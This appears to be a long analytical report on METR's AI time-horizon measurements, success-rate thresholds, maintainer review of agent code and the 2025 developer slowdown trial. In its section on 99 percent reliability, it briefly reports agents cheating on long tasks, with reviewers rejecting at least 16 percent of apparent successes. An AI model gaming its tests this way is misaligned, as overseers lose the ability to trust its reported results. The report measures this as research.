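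In a March post on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of Opus 4.6 after counting every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This change can only improve the model's record, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80 percent horizons of recent models by up to 100 percent and lowered their 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent.

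METR estimates that correcting for errors in the human times would also raise 80 percent horizons, by perhaps 20 percent, though it can't rule out anything from zero to 50 percent. The published ratios of 50 percent to 80 percent horizons are therefore probably somewhat too large, and so are the delays calculated from them. One of METR's alternative fits for Opus 4.6, which also corrects for noisy task times, gives a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. The ratio between them is about 5, half the published one.

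That fit gives every model the same steepness. When METR tested the alternatives by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit, the common steepness did best. If it is right, the 80 percent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every model, so it adds no information about which model is better or how fast models are improving. It still shows how long a task can be before success drops below four in five, but a forecaster who cites both series as evidence of rapid progress is counting much of the same evidence twice.

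### Why nobody can yet measure 99 percent

Many jobs require a success rate above 80 percent. The curve can be used to calculate a horizon for any success rate, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried this soon after METR's original paper. The best model then had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. For that model's curve, the horizon at a higher success rate is the 50 percent horizon divided by the odds of success. At 99 percent the odds are 99 to 1, so the horizon is less than a minute.

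The same extrapolation shows how unreliable such a number is. For Opus 4.5, it gives about 7 seconds using values from the original suite and about 46 seconds using values from the newer one. For Mythos Preview, it gives a little under three and a half minutes. Almost none of the evidence behind these figures comes from the part of the curve they describe, and a small change in the curve's steepness, extended over eight to eleven doublings, changes the result severalfold.

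Measuring a 99 percent horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, according to METR's January note. A model that fails 5 percent of the time would still pass 30 independent tasks about one time in five, so 30 tasks are too few to distinguish it from a model that fails 1 percent of the time. With 300 tasks, even a model that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. METR's current suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. The tasks must also vary, because 300 versions of the same problem could all miss the one circumstance that makes the agent fail in real use.

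Measuring a 99 percent horizon would also require that almost none of the tasks be faulty. If 2 percent of them were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98 percent, and METR would have to report a 99 percent horizon of zero for every model. METR adds on its web page that the tasks would have to be very short, which would make it harder to design them and to time people reliably.

Cheating causes errors in the other direction, and these are already much larger than 1 percent. According to Metavert, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR couldn't produce a robust horizon even at 50 percent. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours with those runs left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted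 as success. METR gave no 80 percent figure for the model.

### Is success half the time too low a bar?

In May 2026, days after METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, Gary Marcus made the best-known case against the 50 percent horizon in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for large language models, argues that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph requiring success only half the time does not address it at all. He also objected to the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph by outgrowing METR's tasks, since there was still plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at an 80 percent success rate, and more at 95 percent.

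He is right that the suite has room to measure an 80 percent horizon, since that horizon is about three hours and the suite's longest tasks take 30 hours. Whether a 50 percent success rate is too low for judging what agents can do depends on what happens when they fail.

For some work, such as a bug fix with a test that fails before the repair and passes after it, failures are easy to detect and somebody can run the agent again. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5 percent of the time. In practice retrying helps less, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-5's results varied from run to run on only about a third of METR's tasks near its 50 percent horizon. If it solves those half the time, always solves another third and always fails the rest, three attempts raise its overall success rate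 from 50 to 62.5 percent, and no number of attempts will raise it above 67 percent.

Quick checking is valuable even without retries, because a person can do the task whenever the agent fails. Suppose a fix would take a developer an hour. Trying the agent first saves time on average if writing the instructions and checking the result take less than 30 minutes in total at a 50 percent success rate, or less than 48 minutes at 80 percent. A developer with a good test may need only five minutes. For this kind of work, an agent is already useful at its 50 percent horizon, and raising its success rate to 80 percent makes it more useful without changing what it's good for.

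Irreversible payments are different, because if an agent pays the wrong supplier and nobody notices until the money has gone, running it again doesn't undo the mistake and may pay the bill twice. Suppose each payment the agent gets right saves five minutes. At 80 percent success, there are four good payments for each bad one, so delegation loses time overall if a mistake takes more than 20 minutes to fix. At 98 percent, there are 49 good payments for each bad one, which raises that limit to about four hours. METR accepts this part of the objection in its note, saying that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult need 98 percent or more before they are worth automating.

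A person could approve each payment first, which would make the failure detectable again. But checking an invoice against an order may take nearly as long as paying it. If paying takes five minutes and checking takes four, the agent has to be right more than 80 percent of the time to save any time.

Evidence from everyday tasks suggests that agents are not close to the standard for unsupervised payments. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays TechCrunch's report on ShellBench, a benchmark in which agents handle material such as emails, calendars and receipts. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 percent of cases. The testers also ran each task three times under identical conditions, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Repeated runs test consistency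 more directly than a time horizon does, but passing all three is a demanding standard. An agent with an independent 80 percent chance of success on each run would do so only 51 percent of the time.

A second reply to Marcus, which Epoch AI discusses but doesn't find persuasive, is that it seems unfair to demand 99 percent success from an AI when skilled people fail benchmark tasks too. METR's human testers succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but on only about half of the one-hour tasks. Epoch AI objects that many of these failures had causes that don't apply to AI models. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and others stopped because they were interrupted or bored. The pay scheme also rewarded testers for guessing quickly and giving up early, since they could then move on to better-paid tasks.

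So the human success rate on METR's tasks is a poor estimate of how often a professional fails at work. The reply is stronger for difficult debugging or research, where experienced people regularly try approaches that don't work and everybody plans for it. It is weak for payments, where the relevant comparison is an accounts clerk's error rate, because nobody would keep a clerk who got one payment in five wrong.

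The third reply is that time horizons grow at a similar rate even when agents must succeed more often. METR describes the trends at 50 and 80 percent success as "very similar" and expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Even Witkin, who rejects most of what people infer from the graph, says that models improve at a similar rate on the 80 percent version. If so, requiring more reliability delays when agents can complete tasks of a given length but doesn't prevent them from getting there.

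The similarity between the two series is good evidence that progress doesn't disappear under the stricter standard, but it is weaker than it looks. Both series come from the same curves, so some of the similarity is built in, and no measured series exists at 99 percent. A stricter standard can also delay by years when agents reach a given horizon. Taken literally, the curve for Mythos Preview puts its 50 percent horizon at about 300 times its 99 percent horizon. That is a little over eight doublings, or nearly three years at four months each and nearly five at seven. A forecaster can reasonably use the shared trend to predict when agents will fix bugs that take a long time to fix, but it doesn't provide an agent's present error rate, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to let the agent make payments this year.

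### A panel's forecasts of 80 percent success

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave 2030 as the date when AI would reach 80 percent success on METR's software tasks of eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. No published result has settled the question, but the measured trend points to an earlier date than either group expected. On its fitted curve, Mythos Preview would complete about 65 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would have to grow from about three hours to eight, or 1.4 doublings. Counting from April 2026, that would take until about autumn 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or early 2027 if it doubles every seven.

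The panel's question is harder than that because it covers tasks of eight hours *or more*. If the typical task in that group takes 16 hours, the horizon must double 2.4 times, and the dates move to early and autumn 2027, both still before 2028.

Later reports are consistent with the faster path. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to that account, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and task lengths are doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate. If the week is a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, dividing it by the ratios in the table above, from about 4 to 10, would put the 80 percent horizon between four and ten hours. That range includes the eight hours in the panel's question, so the superforecasters'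 date may prove more than a year too late and the experts' date about three years too late.

Cheating could still delay the result. If reviewers reject 16 percent of apparent successes on long tasks, as they did in early 2026, a model would need to pass about 95 percent of the automatic tests to have an 80 percent success rate after review.

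## How much do agents lose on messy work judged by people?

An agent can pass every automatic test without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program scores the result. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often tied to other tasks and other people, their goals can change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

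Agents may do worse on messy work judged by people for several reasons. The task may be messier, with features that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, missing context, other people and serious consequences for mistakes. The judge may be stricter, because a person checks more than a set of tests does. The work may also be of a different kind, such as filling in web forms instead of writing code. Each reason has its own evidence and implies its own delay for a forecast, though people often lump them together by saying that the real world is harder.

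### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested for an effect of messiness in their own task suite. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that distinguish benchmark tasks from hard real-world ones, including novelty, limited resources, and an environment that changes during the work. Messy tasks may also take longer, and AI does worse on long tasks, so they controlled for length. At the same length, models still did worse on the messier tasks, and Kwa and colleagues describe their performance there as "much lower".

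When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group, they found that AI performance had improved at a similar rate in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one. If that pattern holds, messiness moves the forecast date back by a roughly fixed number of months, as a higher required success rate does. If progress on the messier tasks had levelled off, a forecast about messy work might have had no realistic date.

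That evidence covers only tasks no messier than those in METR's suite. A program scores even the messiest of these, and none involves working with other agents. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of tasks an AI would have to do to replace a software engineer.

Their analysis of failed runs suggests why agents do worse on messy tasks. They compared 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets aren't fully comparable, because o1 solved more of the easy tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. Agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback on their progress or had to find information they hadn't been given. A programmer can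 see from a failing test that a bug is still there, but somebody writing a plan for a client may get no such feedback until the client reads it.

### Human time depends on which human

METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of issues from METR's own software. If that ratio held across the suite, dividing the horizons by it would roughly convert them to maintainers' time.

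| Model | Horizon in newcomers' time | Horizon in maintainers' time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 10 to 36 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 40 minutes to 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | at least 53 minutes to 3 h 12 min |

The relevant column depends on who would otherwise do the job. The newcomers' times suit a firm that would hire a freelancer. The maintainers' times suit a team deciding whether to give an issue to an agent or to the colleague who wrote the code, and agents look much less impressive by that comparison.

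### Witkin's case against the benchmark

Witkin argues that the suite's tasks are too contrived for us to infer much about real jobs from the horizon, and he quotes METR's own list of differences. Automatic scoring restricts the form an answer can take, which makes tasks less open-ended and leaves less room for judgment. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin credits METR with disclosing these differences but thinks that people who share the graph ignore them.

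In the original paper, METR ran three further experiments, on messiness, on SWE-bench Verified and on its own software, and found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks. This is good evidence against the view that a little realism would make the trend disappear, but it doesn't address Witkin's point about features that are missing from the suite altogether. For example, if no task involves another agent, analyzing those tasks can't show how much another agent would matter.

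His complaint about the size of the human sample is weaker than his complaint about how it was selected. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that people attempted averaged about three and a half successful attempts each, which is few for any single task. If people's times typically differ from the geometric mean by a factor of two, an estimate from three or four people will typically be wrong by a factor of about one and a half. But some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel out across some 80 tasks.

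Errors from choosing unusual people don't cancel out. Most of METR's testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They probably work faster than the average programmer, which would shorten the measured task lengths and make the AI's horizon look too short. Their unfamiliarity with the project has the opposite effect, and the comparison with maintainers suggests this effect can be very large. Witkin is therefore right that the hours on the graph depend heavily on whom METR timed, though the doubling time depends much less on this.

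### Passing the tests and failing the review

METR has since studied automatic scoring more closely than any other item on Witkin's list. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with human review on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, with a range of 20 minutes to four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve each one. METR then ran the tests from the maintainers' solutions, which the agent had not seen.

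The agent passed the tests 38 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 19 to 57 percent. METR's staff also read 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and judged that none could be merged as submitted.

| Problem found in review | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
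| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Eleven of the 15 pull requests had already failed the tests, so only the other four could show a difference between the tests and the reviewers. This makes the result of none in 15 weaker than it sounds. If reviewers accepted half of all work that passed the tests, they would still reject all four about one time in sixteen.

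Apart from failures of core function, problems were about as common in work that passed the tests as in work that failed them, so the test results gave almost no information about documentation, formatting or the agent's own tests. A reviewer also requires work to meet all of these standards at once. If an agent has an independent 50 percent chance of meeting each of the four standards in the table other than core function, it will meet all four only 6 percent of the time. At 80 percent for each, the figure is 41 percent, and at 95 percent it is 81 percent. An agent can therefore improve steadily for a long time while almost none of its work is accepted, and then become useful quite quickly.

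Counting only acceptable pull requests also leaves out partial progress. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. The agent could therefore save a developer time without finishing any job, as long as reading and understanding its code didn't take longer than the time saved. These are rough estimates by METR's staff, who had not written the original code. Both projects are also large and strict, and the agent had only basic tools and no project-specific examples, so it might have produced acceptable work with a better set-up or on a less demanding project.

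The same study's results suggest that newcomers don't always need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so if its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, it should pass about 45 percent of the time on 1.3-hour tasks. It passed 38 percent, though the 1.3 hours was maintainers' time. If newcomers would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, the curve would predict only 7 to 18 percent. The sample is small, but the whole confidence interval for the 38 percent lies above that range. One likely reason is that these projects discuss everything in public and document their code well, so a newcomer has less to find out. METR also chose issues with good tests, which tend to have clear requirements. The penalty for unfamiliarity probably varies a lot between projects, and forecasters should not apply a factor of 5 to 18 to every software task.

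### What happened when maintainers did the judging

METR published a larger review in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, judged 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They either accepted each change or requested revisions and explained why.

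Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR measured how often they reject good work by mixing in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 percent of an agent's work, for example, its adjusted score is 34/0.68 = 50 percent, meaning that its work is accepted half as often as the human solutions.

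After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged about half of the agents' test-passing work. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' judgments than when based on the tests. Maintainers rejected some of the work for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but they rejected other work because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

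The human control makes this much stronger evidence than the 2025 study, because without it a critic could have blamed the rejections on fussy reviewers. But the control included only 47 solutions, so the true human acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. In the example above, that means the adjusted score of 50 percent could be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old solutions.

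Other choices favoured the agents. METR asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study among work that passed. The changes were also small. The human solutions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. Larger changes give an agent more chances to break a convention or misunderstand the design, so their acceptance rate could well be lower.

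METR does not conclude that the agents were unable to write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work before it is merged. A comment such as "add the missing documentation" might have been enough to make many of the rejected changes acceptable. Whether work corrected this way should count depends on the forecast. The researchers' survey specified a payment site built "without more input from humans", so a maintainer's corrections would break its conditions. A forecast about how much of a project's code comes from AI could fairly include work that an agent revised after review.

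### How review changes a time horizon

A small calculation shows how sensitive a horizon is to the judge. Let q be the share of test-passing work that reviewers accept, and suppose that q is the same for tasks of every length. Half of all work is then accepted when the chance of passing the tests is 0.5/q. Putting this into METR's curve gives

h_review = h₅₀ × 2^(ln(2q − 1) / b).

For GPT-5, with its original horizon of 137 minutes and b of 0.565, the results are as follows.

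| Test-passing work that reviewers accept | 50 percent horizon after review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 1 h 13 min |
| 68% | 39 minutes |
| 55% | 8 minutes |
| 50% or less | none |

At 50 percent acceptance, the agent would have to pass every test to get half its work accepted, and no task is short enough for that. In the table's 68 percent row, an agent whose code was as good as the human solutions would lose more than two-thirds of its horizon if a scorer counted the maintainers' raw decisions, which is why the human control matters. Raising acceptance from 55 to 68 percent would lengthen the horizon almost fivefold, even if the agent passed no more tests than before.

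The delay from stricter judging is therefore harder to express in months than the delay from a higher success rate. It depends on how acceptance changes as models improve, and there is little evidence on that. In METR's larger review, maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this only weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, making it indistinguishable from zero. Among the three projects, maintainers' scores rose much more slowly than test scores in Sphinx but seemed to rise faster in scikit-learn.

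Slower growth in percentage points would not necessarily mean that agents' work was getting worse by human standards, either. If test scores rise by 20 points a year and maintainers always accept half of what passes, the share of work they accept rises by only 10 points a year, even though the quality of the passing work hasn't changed.

The reasons for rejection give some grounds for optimism. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable work hardly rose, but on many issues the work went from failing the tests to having only poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the code quality. GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models on code quality, so an agent's test score is a poor guide to how maintainers will judge its work. None of these models is newer than late 2025, and the acceptance rate for the much stronger models of late 2026 may be very different.

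Training may explain part of the gap. Developers have improved models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring, so models get more practice at passing tests than at writing clear documentation. METR suggests that the gap could close if language models become good enough at judging work to score it during training on softer standards, such as clear documentation. METR thinks it fairly unlikely that future agents will be able to ignore some of these standards, even though they remember more and type faster than people, because good structure helps on any large project.

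### Other kinds of work

The work discussed so far has been software, where agents are strong. In 2025, agents' time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both areas double every four months, computer use trails software by about two years, and if they double every seven months, by three to four. A forecast about "any computer task" could therefore be off by years even if the same forecast restricted to programming came true on time.

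Equal growth is a less reliable assumption here than it was for messy software tasks. A model with better vision could close part of the gap in one step, so treating the 2025 ratio as a constant would be a mistake.

Scores on computer-use tests can also overstate how often agents finish a task, because some tests give credit for partial completion. In an invented example, an agent books a trip in 20 steps and has an independent 97 percent chance of getting each one right. It would average 97 percent on a test that scores each step, but only 54 percent on a test that requires the correct ticket, because it must get all 20 steps right. Partial scores can be useful for tracking progress, but a forecast that an agent will do the job on its own requires the score for full completion.

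Even within programming, a buyer may not be able to tell from an agent's time horizon which freelance jobs it would manage, because success on the SWE-Lancer benchmark showed no correlation with a job's price. Kwa and colleagues describe SWE-Lancer as about 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with total payments of over $1 million, or an average of more than $700 a job.

Work that depends on judgment is the hardest to score, because there may be no agreed answer to test against. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update, choosing ones that bear on whether AI could automate AI research. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then rated. Another was to score philosophical arguments, on which the models did worse than people.

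METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level at designing evaluations that METR called "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if being useful to METR requires more than clearing the bar, or if the better rating describes the strongest model's general level rather than any finished evaluation. The lack of useful evaluations is evidence against the claim that agents can already do this part of a researcher's job, but it is weak evidence about how soon they might.

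OpenAI reported a similar gap in the same week. Its models did worse on real tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original suite. The suite's tasks are easier to do and to check, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of needing judgment. That would require tasks that differ only in how people check the results.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Establishing a trend requires applying the same standard to every model over several years. A program can easily rerun an old test on a new model, but human judges take time, disagree with one another and may expect more as AI improves. When METR's maintainers reviewed code that projects had already merged, they rejected about a third of it.

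## Why were experienced developers slower with AI in 2025, and what has changed since?

In METR's trial of early 2025, developers took 19 percent longer on tasks for which they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Uplift, the change in a person's speed or output from access to AI, was therefore negative. Yet AI should speed up a skilled developer at least a little, even if most of the code it writes can't be merged as it stands, because the developer can repair that code, ask for another attempt, or ignore the AI and write the code by hand.

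### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made about 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and requested features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether to allow or forbid generative AI on each issue. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, when AI was allowed, and could still use search engines when it was forbidden. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the issues took two hours on average.

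Listing the tasks first mattered because AI can change how much work appears to get done. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which a developer can raise by writing longer code or splitting a change into smaller pieces, without accomplishing more. In METR's trial, splitting up a task after the assignment would not have made it count twice.

When developers used AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands. They usually used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After finishing an issue, they submitted their code to the project as usual and made any changes the reviewer requested. They reported their working time before and after review, so the measured time covers the work needed to pass review as well as the tests.

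On raw averages, tasks took 34 percent longer with AI. But the tasks in the AI group had also turned out slightly harder, since developers had predicted an average of 116 minutes without AI for them, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the regression

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's prediction of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. It came out at 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The true slowdown for this group could therefore have been very small, although three-quarters of the developers were individually slower with AI.

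### Developers believed they had been faster

Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated the reduction at 20 percent. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes by their prediction, 80 by their later estimate, and 119 by the measured effect. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that actual times were about 56 percent longer than expected.

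Outside experts made worse predictions. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39 percent, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. The forecasts were short-range and the outcome was precisely defined, so vague wording can't explain the errors.

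METR considers the gap between expected and actual speed better supported than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but it is far from a 20 percent time saving. METR also expects the gap to hold in more settings than the slowdown. It considered making the gap its headline but decided this would play down a real, measured slowdown.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI better, but they overestimated how much it would help on all of them. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was largest where they expected the smallest savings.

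Part of the explanation may be that working with AI felt easier. Some developers said it took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the study. A tired developer might reasonably accept a slower method that takes less concentration. But this means a survey of these developers would have shown positive uplift even though their measured uplift was negative.

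### What probably slowed them down

METR labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting took about 4 percent. If a task grew from 100 to 119 minutes, those two activities would take up about 15 of the 119 minutes.

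Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI. They could stop using it whenever it slowed them down, so a persistent slowdown is hard to explain unless they misjudged its value or had another reason to use it.

Another factor was the developers' familiarity with the projects. The slowdown was larger on types of task they knew well, and AI seemed more useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when somebody saves or shares code) for the first time thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

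Project size also seems to have mattered, since developers reported that AI made unwanted changes in other parts of the code. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the code it wrote. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue, then discarded the result and started again by hand.

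The fifth likely cause was knowledge that nobody had written down. A maintainer may know that a strange-looking line keeps the code compatible with an old version of the software, but an AI without that context might remove it. Supplying that context takes time, and an expert may not realise it is missing until the AI makes a mistake.

The evidence on nine other causes was mixed or unclear. Developers might have used AI too much because they were in an experiment, but those who said they used it normally had a similar slowdown. Developers wrote 47 percent more code with AI relative to the predicted length of the task, which could mean that they took on more work, but could also be chance. Lack of practice might also have slowed them. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, and although the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, one person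 is too few to show whether practice was the reason.

METR found evidence against the other six causes, most of which would have made the slowdown an artefact of the study.

| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar code editor | Developers using comparable editors in both conditions were 24% slower with AI |
| Use of AI when it was forbidden | Reviewers found 3 cases in 54 recordings |
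| Developers leaving assigned tasks unfinished | Those who finished all of them were 21% slower with AI |
| Inaccurate time reports | Recording lengths gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| The choice of statistical method | Other methods gave similar results |
| Outdated models | Developers mostly used models that were leading at the time |

This analysis is good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much weaker evidence about why, because METR had too few tasks to test so many explanations reliably. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to most software developers, other occupations or later AI. They say it is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better ways of using the same models might have helped even in this setting.

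Earlier trials, under different conditions, had found that AI made developers more productive. In one, freelancers wrote a simple web server and finished 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They could see the tests their code had to pass. In three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks when they had an AI assistant, with larger gains among the less experienced. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports that these experiments were published in *Management Science*. The assistant only suggested code completions, so the 2026 publication is not new evidence about agents.

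*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) concludes from these trials that AI helps most when tasks are well defined and developers know less about the project, while experts may lose time. This conclusion fits the differences within METR's trial. But the trials also used different tools and measured different outcomes, so comparing their headline results can't show how much of the difference comes from experience.

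### How an hour-long horizon can coexist with a slowdown

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon of about an hour describes an agent working alone on self-contained tasks, while the trial measured experts using a tool on familiar code that had to meet a high standard. An agent can complete half of hour-long benchmark tasks and still slow an expert down, because the horizon leaves out the time the expert spends writing instructions and checking and fixing the result.

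METR's August 2025 review of agent-written code helps connect the two results because it used 18 issues from projects in the trial. METR concluded that the core programming in these issues was no harder for the agent than benchmark tasks of about an hour. The slowdown could therefore have happened even if the trial's tasks weren't unusually difficult to program. METR suspects that automatic scoring explains part of the gap between the two results.

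In that review, a task took 78 minutes by hand, the pass rate was 38 percent, and a passing attempt took 26 minutes to repair. These figures make it possible to estimate what happens when a developer delegates a task, if we also assume that writing the prompt and reviewing the result takes 15 minutes, which METR did not measure.

Let T be the time the task takes by hand, p the chance that the agent passes, r the time to repair a passing attempt, and c the overhead of prompting and review. If the developer discards every failed attempt and does those tasks by hand, the expected time is

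c + p·r + (1 − p)·T = 15 + 0.38 × 26 + 0.62 × 78 ≈ 73 minutes.

The saving is about 5 minutes, or 6 percent. A developer could instead repair every attempt, including the failures. METR put the average repair time for all the attempts it reviewed at 42 minutes, so the total would be 15 + 42 = 57 minutes, a saving of 27 percent.

Both savings depend on the assumed overhead.

| Prompting and review | Total if failed attempts are discarded | Total if all attempts are repaired |
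|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 63 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 73 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 78 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 36 minutes | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 51 minutes | 109 minutes | 93 minutes |

A developer who discards failures loses time once the overhead exceeds about 20 minutes, while one who repairs every failure loses time once it exceeds 36 minutes. A 19 percent slowdown would stretch the task to 93 minutes, which would require about 35 minutes of overhead when discarding failures or 51 minutes when repairing them all. A few unsuccessful prompts and a careful reading of unfamiliar code could take that long. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), some users of newer agents still say they spend more time prompting and reviewing than the agent saves them.

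The other assumptions probably make delegation look better than it was. A developer starting on a new issue would not have the maintainers' tests, so they would need another way to find out that an attempt had failed. METR's staff also estimated the repair times by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution, which a developer at work would not have.

The calculation also assumes that tasks the agent fails take no longer by hand than the ones it passes. If the passed tasks would instead have taken 60 minutes on average, the failed ones would have taken 89. Discarding failures would then take 80 minutes in total, which is a small loss instead of a small saving.

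The small sample adds further uncertainty. METR estimated repair times for only 15 attempts, of which four (27 percent) had passed, compared with 38 percent of the full set of runs. Using 27 percent instead of 38 would raise the total for discarding failures to 79 minutes, again a slight loss. The 42-minute average repair time comes from the same sample, which has a higher share of failures than the full set. METR's figures imply that a failed attempt takes about 48 minutes to repair, so with a 38 percent pass rate the average repair would take about 40 minutes and the total including repairs would fall from 57 minutes to 55.

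The trial's developers also did not usually hand over a whole task and wait for the result. They could do part of it themselves, correct the AI along the way, or stop using it. The arithmetic therefore can't reproduce the 19 percent slowdown, but it shows that an agent with the measured pass rate could make an expert faster or slower, depending on the overhead.

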